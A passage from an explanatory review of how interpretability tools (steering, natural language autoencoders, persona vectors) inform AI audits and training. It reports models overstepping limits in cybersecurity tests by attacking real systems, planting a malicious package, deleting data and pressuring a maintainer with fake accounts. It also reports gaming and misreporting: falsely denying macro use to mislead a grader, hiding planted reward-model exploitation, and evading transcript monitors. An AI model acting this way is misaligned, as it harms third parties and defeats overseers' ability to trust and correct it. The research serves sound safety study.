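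The direction of the effect on behavior can also vary. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which also steers open models toward and away from test awareness, warns that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests when it thinks they have no real consequences. A honeypot would overstate the danger of such a model, and suppressing its test awareness would improve its score.

These studies cannot easily check whether a steered model behaves as it would in real use, since nobody knows what that behavior is. Hua and colleagues addressed this by deliberately training evaluation awareness into an open model with synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses invented documents to give a model a chosen belief or habit. Google DeepMind's team values such models because researchers know what they put in, and so can tell whether a method finds or removes it. But a deliberately trained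 habit may be easier to remove than one that arises in ordinary training. Another study of this kind, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, found that open models almost never mentioned tests in honeypot scenarios, and that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Developers could make that change without access to a model's internals.

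### Whether steering reveals misbehavior or causes it

A skeptic can argue that the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved because steering had damaged it. It deleted the files without reasoning aloud about doing so, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves in these scenarios. Anthropic considered that steering might have pushed the model into taking every available action without thinking about the ethics, or might have weakened its reasoning.

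The vectors might also contain more than one idea. If a vector for "test" also carries some of what makes the model behave ethically, subtracting it would remove both. This is plausible, since one vector in Hewitt's experiments produced four different behaviors at different strengths. Anthropic could not rule out this possibility, but considered it less likely because neither the prompts nor the features it used were about good or bad behavior. The random features are little help here because they may have nothing to do with the scenario, so a vector that weakened the model's caution would still stand out. A stricter control would use meaningful directions unrelated to testing, such as ones for caution or politeness.

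Anthropic's best evidence against the objection comes from unsteered responses. The researchers collected ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 honeypots. Among the responses that never mentioned a test, those in which the four features were more active were somewhat less likely to show misbehavior. The features predicted misbehavior better than chance, but only weakly, so they account for a small part of the difference between good and bad responses. This makes it likely that recognition affects behavior to some degree, but it doesn't show that the model would misbehave the full 8–9% of the time if it believed the scenarios were real.

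That figure is likely an overestimate because it is the highest of 14 results. But it could also be too low, because steering did not remove every sign that the model recognized the test, and any remaining recognition could have made the model behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic wrote that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough to predict what it does in the real world, and called for more realistic tests.

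### Whether a repaired test counts as a changed decision

The simplest objection is that Anthropic released the model anyway. Defenders can reply that a test result informs a release decision whatever the outcome. If the model recognizes the test, the developer doesn't know what a misbehavior score of 0% means. Steering gave Anthropic a second measurement, which could have come out badly. When steered, the earlier snapshot sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4, and if the finished model had done the same, Anthropic would have had a reason to delay.

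Google DeepMind's team adds that better test scenarios cannot fully replace steering. It expects developers to find it very difficult, at least in the long run, to write scenarios realistic enough to fool their models, and it expects steering to fail in different ways from rewriting the scenarios. The realism filter's results support this to some extent, since the filter removed only about a quarter of the model's awareness of being tested.

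The reply shows that the audit was useful, but not that Anthropic would have held Sonnet 4.5 back without it. The company has not said so, and the behavioral evidence it cited makes it more likely that it would have released the model on the same terms. Anthropic made the more limited claim that the white-box work "contributed significantly to our understanding" of evaluation awareness, and it recommended making such audits a standard part of testing before release.

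One reader of DeepMind's post asked whether Anthropic had considered steering Sonnet 4.5 in production. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a developer could add the vector instead of subtracting it and leave it on for every user. That would be a white-box change to a released model, but the developer would first have to show that the vector doesn't make the model less capable or cause it to refuse too often.

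## Reading what a model thinks but does not say

Steering alters a model's activations, while other tools try to put into words what the activations already contain, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested or a goal it never mentions. Anthropic has used such tools in pre-release audits and in investigations of real incidents. The investigators usually also had the model's transcripts, so outsiders can ask what reading the activations added.

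### A hidden objective planted on purpose

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran an experiment they called an auditing game. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find out what it was. Amodei cited this experiment in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe it as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training text included invented documents about a fictional paper from the University of Oxford. The paper supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor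 had to discover the hidden objective behind these behaviors, which was to please reward models by exploiting their known errors.

Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model, as a customer would, and failed. Access clearly mattered, but the result does not show whether the weights or the data were decisive, because the fourth team had neither.

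Later work suggested that the SAE's usefulness depended heavily on its training data. Bricken and colleagues built an AI agent to play the same game. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed when that text left them out. The SAE may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

The game shows that auditors with generous access can find an objective that someone deliberately taught a model and described in its training data. A developer auditing a new model does not know whether it has a flaw, and there may be no document that describes one. No decision depended on the game's outcome, because nobody planned to release the model.

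### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that needs no such documents, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make an NLA from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training repeats these steps many times:

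1. The researchers take an activation h from a layer in the middle or later part of the model, and scale it to a length of 1.
2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
4. The researchers calculate the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖², the same measure as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error.
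5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards.

The researchers measure success by comparing the reconstructor's squared error with that of always guessing the average activation. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), the average activation is (0.6, 0.4), and the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.6). Guessing the average gives an error of 0.16 and the reconstructor's error is 0.04, so the score is 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75. The real score uses average errors over many activations, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs in the study.

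The procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This alone brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Without this step, some early runs drifted into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers also looked for a code in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it probably relied mostly on the plain meaning of the words.

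Because the descriptions are text, a researcher can edit one and see whether the model's behavior changes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse (and the carrots with cheese), rebuilt activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that the description captured a plan that affected what the model wrote.

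An activation oracle is a related tool that answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they know from the text. Asking a direct question is convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the oracles' scores by around 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. An NLA works without a question, so its output can include things nobody thought to ask about.

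### The planted objective again

The same researchers used the Haiku model with the planted objective to test NLAs against other tools. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the 2025 game. It could talk to the model, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination. Neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the invented documents. The auditor succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

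| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | The auditor could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher win rate | No reliable gain |

Earlier tools had not reliably led auditors to the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate where it did not belong, and found that the NLA's description of the response mentioned known biases of reward models. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

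Search also worked very well when the auditor looked in the right place. With only the pretraining text, the auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. It did worse with all the data because it assumed that bad behavior came from the later stages of training and searched there. A developer has all its own training data, so the last row of the table is closest to a real audit, and the NLA did help in that case.

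Two details make the result less general. The output of an NLA that read a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, did not mention reward models, and an auditor would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers also revised the earlier study's grading rules, which had given too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. They tuned the new rules on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then kept the rules fixed. The NLA helped the auditor connect the odd behaviors to a cause, but not find significantly more of them. Knowing the cause is more useful to a developer deciding how to retrain a model than to one deciding whether its behavior is safe enough for release.

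### Tracing a fault to training data

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model. Early training checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each involving a different language. In all five, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

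The model seemed to have fixed on a guess about the user's native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. Training on such examples could teach a model to look for subtle signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

Here, reading a frontier model's activations led its developer to a fault in its training data. Whether the finding changed a decision is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report that Anthropic corrected the data or retrained the model because of it. When Anthropic announced the tool, it wrote that it had already used NLAs "to improve Claude's safety", so a fix may well have followed. But the strange answers were visible in ordinary transcripts. A developer who searched the training data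 for English prompts with Russian responses would have found the faulty examples without reading activations, though the NLA made the right guess easier, and perhaps quicker, to reach.

In another case from the audit, automated behavioral tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked part of this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an answer, and these also showed the earlier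 calculation outweighing the tool's result. The explanation could have mattered to the release, because a planned deception would have worried Anthropic more. But it was reassuring, so it would have given a developer that was going to release the model no reason to change course.

In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its visible output did not mention a grader, but the NLA's descriptions of the model's internals referred to one and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

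Anthropic had also seen signs of this kind of behavior in the model's visible output. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The model had written notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer, and had added excessive caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the training environments before continuing. This was a decision about a frontier model's training, and the evidence Anthropic cited for it was text that could be read without interpretability tools.

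### Descriptions that nobody can fully check

NLAs often get details wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 tool on a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular royal chronicle. Descriptions were more often right about the general theme than about specifics. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training may not solve the problem.

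The researchers found two partial checks on whether a claim in a description was true. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Removing a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction of the activation more than removing a false one, but this effect was too noisy to settle individual cases. The researchers therefore looked for repeated themes in the descriptions and put little weight on any single striking sentence.

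The researchers could test these checks only on claims about the text the model had read. There is no text against which to check a claim that the model suspects a test or is looking for an excuse. For test awareness, they instead varied how likely the model should be to suspect a test. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real traffic, more often when the researchers steered the model toward recognizing tests, and generally no more often, and sometimes less, when the prompts were more realistic. The frequency changed in the expected directions even when the model's own output hardly ever mentioned a test.

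In the Opus 4.6 evaluations, the NLA's descriptions added information missing from the transcripts. The researchers counted the model as aware of being tested in a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in its output. The rate in transcripts of real coding work was 4%, from two transcripts that were both conversations about designing evaluations. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and its reasoning mentioned no suspicion, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

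The method can also miss awareness that the model states in its output. On the blackmail evaluation as a whole, the NLA found less awareness than a simple reading of the output did, apparently because the 50 tokens often did not include the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion. The researchers consider the percentages useful for comparing evaluations, but not as estimates of how strongly the model believed anything. A simpler black-box alternative is to ask the model afterward whether the transcript came from a test, but a deceptive model might lie, and the question could lead it to notice clues it had missed.

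A model might also hold information that it cannot put into words. The researchers note that a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other white-box methods can detect it. The computation required is a more immediate obstacle. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Agents can work for hours and produce far longer transcripts, so investigators have to choose which parts to read.

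### Claude models on the open internet

In 2026, Anthropic investigated several incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic's evaluation partner, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the two affected organizations Anthropic was able to reach by the end of July had not noticed the activity.

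Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had a nearly identical name. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
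- An internal research model went looking for a target that had shut down and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped after it recognized the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up on a task that it had made impossible by accident. A fault in the testing software prevented this, and the model went on to attack a third party's machine.

Anthropic found all four incidents by searching text. It first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which found three of them. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This turned up the fourth incident again, which had come to light in August, and nothing else as severe.

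Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and it was hard to tell whether it believed this. If it did, the main fault lay with the misconfigured test. In July Anthropic largely accepted the model's account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

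Most of the evidence for the new judgment came from experiments that did not need the model's internals. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. These copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labeled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions during the incident. The researchers also stopped the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. It said they might in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers told it that its reply was a private note the operators would not read. Asking the question in these two ways therefore also gave some sign that the model was withholding something.

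The researchers then edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond the test's boundaries stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

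### What the internals added to the transcripts

Anthropic also applied two white-box tools to the Mythos 5 transcript: an NLA and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, or 19%, the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the model's own text at that point did not question the simulation. The template lens found traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

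Both results fit the idea that the model had doubts it never wrote down. But the difference in the template lens result is small, and the 44 actions would be stronger evidence if the researchers knew how often the NLA describes a simulated system as real. Anthropic called the white-box results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive.

The model's answers to follow-up questions produced even weaker evidence. Of the 2,430 answers that called the environment simulated and the actions harmless, 103 (about 4%) had NLA descriptions that repeatedly indicated the model was rationalizing. One described it as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic pointed out that this description may only summarize the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

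A comparison in the internal research model's case was more informative. That model often answered that it would not proceed against a real target and then continued anyway. The NLA showed a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of 210 such answers, but no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. This makes it less likely that the NLA shows rationalization everywhere, although 10 cases are few.

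Anthropic wrote that it trusted the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The white-box results were consistent with conclusions that the other experiments already supported. They may have made Anthropic more willing to say that the model's stated belief was "perhaps not genuine", but that claim also rested on other evidence.

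A separate incident in July 2026 allows a check on this. Agents in a cybersecurity test at AISI took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Unlike in the other incidents, AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, counted 19 instances across 122 attempts by all the agents tested and said AISI knew of no real-world harm. The discovery again came from outside the model, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems (AISI, *Incident Report*).

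AISI's researchers put the model in simulated versions of the test and asked it questions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These conclusions closely match Anthropic's about the earlier incidents, and they came from the model's actions and words. The AISI researchers recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. An evaluator who follows this advice has less need to know what the model believed.

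### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic made most of its immediate changes before finishing the investigation. By August 31 it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. It had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a testing environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to check that each exercise is solvable, state its limits as instructions, and monitor it while it runs. At that point Anthropic was still using interpretability methods to study the models' internal state, so findings from that work are unlikely to have prompted these changes.

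The September assessment led to further changes, which behavioral evidence also explains. Anthropic added three scenarios to its standard pre-release tests, including capture-the-flag tasks that the model cannot solve without leaving the permitted area. On those tasks, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also tested whether an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%. Advocates of white-box methods have long warned that written reasoning can mislead a monitor, but in this case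 the researchers greatly improved detection by removing text, without using white-box methods.

One of Anthropic's most important conclusions was that it had made a mistake in training Mythos 5 by removing environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had trained one version of the model with early versions of these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests but was more pleasant to use, and Anthropic released it because the difference in alignment was within the usual variation between training runs. The evidence that this was a mistake is a later experiment in which more training of this kind lowered the average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. An AI grader assigned the scores by reading transcripts.

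In its release document for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic released the model, and later wrote that its pre-release audit had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. The interpretability analyses had described a problem that behavioral tests had already found, but had not shown how serious it could become.

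White-box evidence could matter more for explaining why newer models behaved better, a question the incidents left open. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or models recognizing more often that they were in a test. Behavior in a simulation cannot easily separate the two explanations. Researchers could use an NLA to compare how often the older and newer models represent the situation as a test in runs where they behave well. The NLA's developers have shown that its measure of test awareness moves in the right direction, but not that a given score means the same thing in two different models.

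## Persona features and persona vectors as a guide to training

Most of the audits described so far examined a model after it had learned its behavior. Findings about internals could matter earlier if they helped a developer decide which training data to leave out or when to stop a run. The most developed proposal of this kind concerns personas (consistent patterns of behavior such as flattery or malice). In 2025, researchers identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to particular personas. They suggested using these directions to screen data, monitor training, and keep a model from picking up bad traits.

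The work began with the discovery of emergent misalignment. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In a later experiment, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank. The discovery worried developers because a narrow fault in the training data could change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks, and the training loss gives little sign of this.

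### How OpenAI found a "toxic persona"

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al.), published by OpenAI in June 2025, offered an explanation. It first showed that insecure code was only one of many possible triggers. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad advice.

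To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they compared it before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with about 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer, using text from its pretraining.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
3. They kept the 1,000 features with notable increases and steered the original model with each one.
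4. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.
5. They read the texts that activated those ten features most.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

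Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the fine-tuning fields. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with that character's other habits. Some of the o3-mini models trained on bad advice referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

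The researchers became more optimistic about SAEs, which had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods. But Soligo and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, also found the direction with a simpler method. They took the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers and got a vector that could cause or suppress misalignment. The SAE's main advantage was that it split the change into parts that people could recognize, such as sarcasm. This split depends partly on judgment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which repeats the comparison on open models, researchers chose features by hand and favored descriptions that mentioned jailbreaks, toxicity or manipulation. Such descriptions can predict a feature's effect poorly, so the steering tests are better evidence.

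### An early warning and an easy repair

The result most relevant to a developer came from mixed datasets. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad examples in each. Misalignment appeared in their behavioral test when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the behavioral score was still zero.

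The feature's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, although this model too scored zero on the main misalignment test. Other behavioral tests also revealed problems, as the model was more likely to pretend it had used tools it lacked and to remove safety checks.

These were easy conditions for an audit, as the researchers acknowledge. They already knew what the bad behavior was and could elicit it with a fixed set of questions. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be one of the largest changes in the model. Ordinary post-training is longer and changes many things at once. To test how much their method depended on knowing the behavior, the researchers ranked features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.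 But someone would have had to pick them out of that list, and the researchers did not know how well the steering tests would work without a known behavior to measure.

A developer who noticed emergent misalignment could reverse most of it with a little good data, without examining the model's features. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and fine-tuning it on a similar amount of correct health advice cut the score to 0.5%.

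This repair may be less complete than it appears from the scores. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work in which harmless fine-tuning hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original bad data. A feature that remained active in such a model would be a good reason to distrust the repair, but the tests of the toxic persona feature were not designed to check for this.

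### How to build a persona vector

OpenAI started from a change in a model and looked for a feature that explained it. Runjin Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on persona vectors works in the opposite direction, starting from a named trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and adapts it to models that have only been through pretraining.

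Suppose the trait is "evil", meaning that the model tries to harm or manipulate people. Researchers write one prompt that encourages the trait and another that discourages it, and have the model answer the same questions under both. One question might ask what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet. An evil answer would advise keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that don't show what they should. They record the activations at one layer, average them over the words of each answer, and then average over all the answers of each kind. The persona vector is the difference:

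v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

This is the difference-in-means method again, applied to a whole character instead of a topic. If activations average (4, 5) on the evil answers and (1, 1) on the harmless ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation onto this direction is the dot product of the two.

*Knowingly Wrong* reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the corresponding trait. The vectors might therefore be useful during training, because a developer could measure the movement with a few prompts instead of generating and grading thousands of answers.

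There is also some evidence that the directions exist long before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished model. This fits OpenAI's account that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model has already learned.

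### Scoring data before training on it

The most practical use of a persona vector is to screen data. A training example consists of a prompt x and an answer y that the model should learn to give. Researchers first have the untrained model write its own answer, y′, to the same prompt. They then calculate the example's projection difference:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a(x, y) is the average activation over the training answer, and a(x, y′) is the average over the model's own answer. A high score means the training answer is further along the trait's direction than the model's own answer, so training on it should push the model toward the trait.

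Suppose the evil direction is (0.6, 0.8), a training answer has the activation (3, 1), and the model's own answer to the same prompt has (1, 0.5). Their projections are 2.6 and 1.0. The score is the difference, 1.6, so the example looks risky. Another prompt asks for a villain's speech. The training answer has the activation (3, 2) and the model's own has (3, 1.75), which gives projections of 3.4 and 3.2 and a score of only 0.2. This training answer is more "evil" than the risky one, but training on it would change the model little, because the model already writes villains this way. Averaging the scores over a dataset estimates how far training on it would push the model toward evil.

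Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concept Influence* that the formula is a simplified form of influence functions, an older technique that estimates how each training example changes a model's parameters. The simplification ignores how parameters interact and assumes that what a model learns from one text carries over directly to others. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with projection differences and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. A cruder version that scores only the training answer, without the subtraction, took 57 seconds.

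The researchers then tested whether the scores picked out the right examples. They built datasets on topics including medical advice, opinions, code and mathematics, made half the examples harmless and half bad, and used them to fine-tune two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally made the retrained model less evil. Training on only the top 10–20% sometimes made it more evil than training on the full mixture.

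The scores worked best when the bad data resembled the questions in the final test. On data from a different domain, such as mathematics with mistakes in it, they were less reliable than influence functions, and the crude version sometimes failed completely. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to prevent emergent misalignment, which is surprising because the harmful data and the harmful behavior come from different domains. Obviously evil answers get high scores, but a moderation filter or a human reader would probably catch them too.

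Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on real data. They fine-tuned a small open model on a public collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. The crude version did best here. Trained on only the 5% of the data that it rated safest, the model reached the same 67 with an evil score of 0.8. Matching the benchmark score with a twentieth of the data is useful, though the evil score was just 1.5 points or so lower.

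### Forecasts that need no activations

These tools compete with methods that only read the data or watch the model's behavior. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that predicts from a dataset's content which kinds of misbehavior training on it will cause, then uses that prediction to find the rows responsible. On UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, removing those rows generally led to less misalignment than removing rows flagged by a plain classifier, though the two methods tied on one of the four models tested.

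Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predicted emergent misalignment from behavior alone. They fine-tuned five open models on bad advice in one field and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers there and in other fields. After a standard statistical transformation (the probit, which stretches out rates close to 0% and 100%), the two rates fell close to a straight line:

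probit(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the training field)

For example, suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time has a probit of 0 in medicine and a predicted probit of −0.5 elsewhere, or a rate of about 31%. If it gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the predicted rate elsewhere is 50%. For each pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted different models and training settings. When the researchers tested the line on a model left out of the fit, it typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% in sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

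They also found that updating only the last few layers let a model learn the narrow behavior with less effect on other fields, at least for unsafe advice. The method uses the model's structure but doesn't require interpreting activations. Its forecast, like a persona vector, depends on knowing which bad behavior to count.

### Watching a model while it trains

A developer could also leave the training data unchanged and monitor the model during training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested this on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they built a direction in the model's activations. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved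 along each direction. A separate model was trained to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven shifts, and it raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

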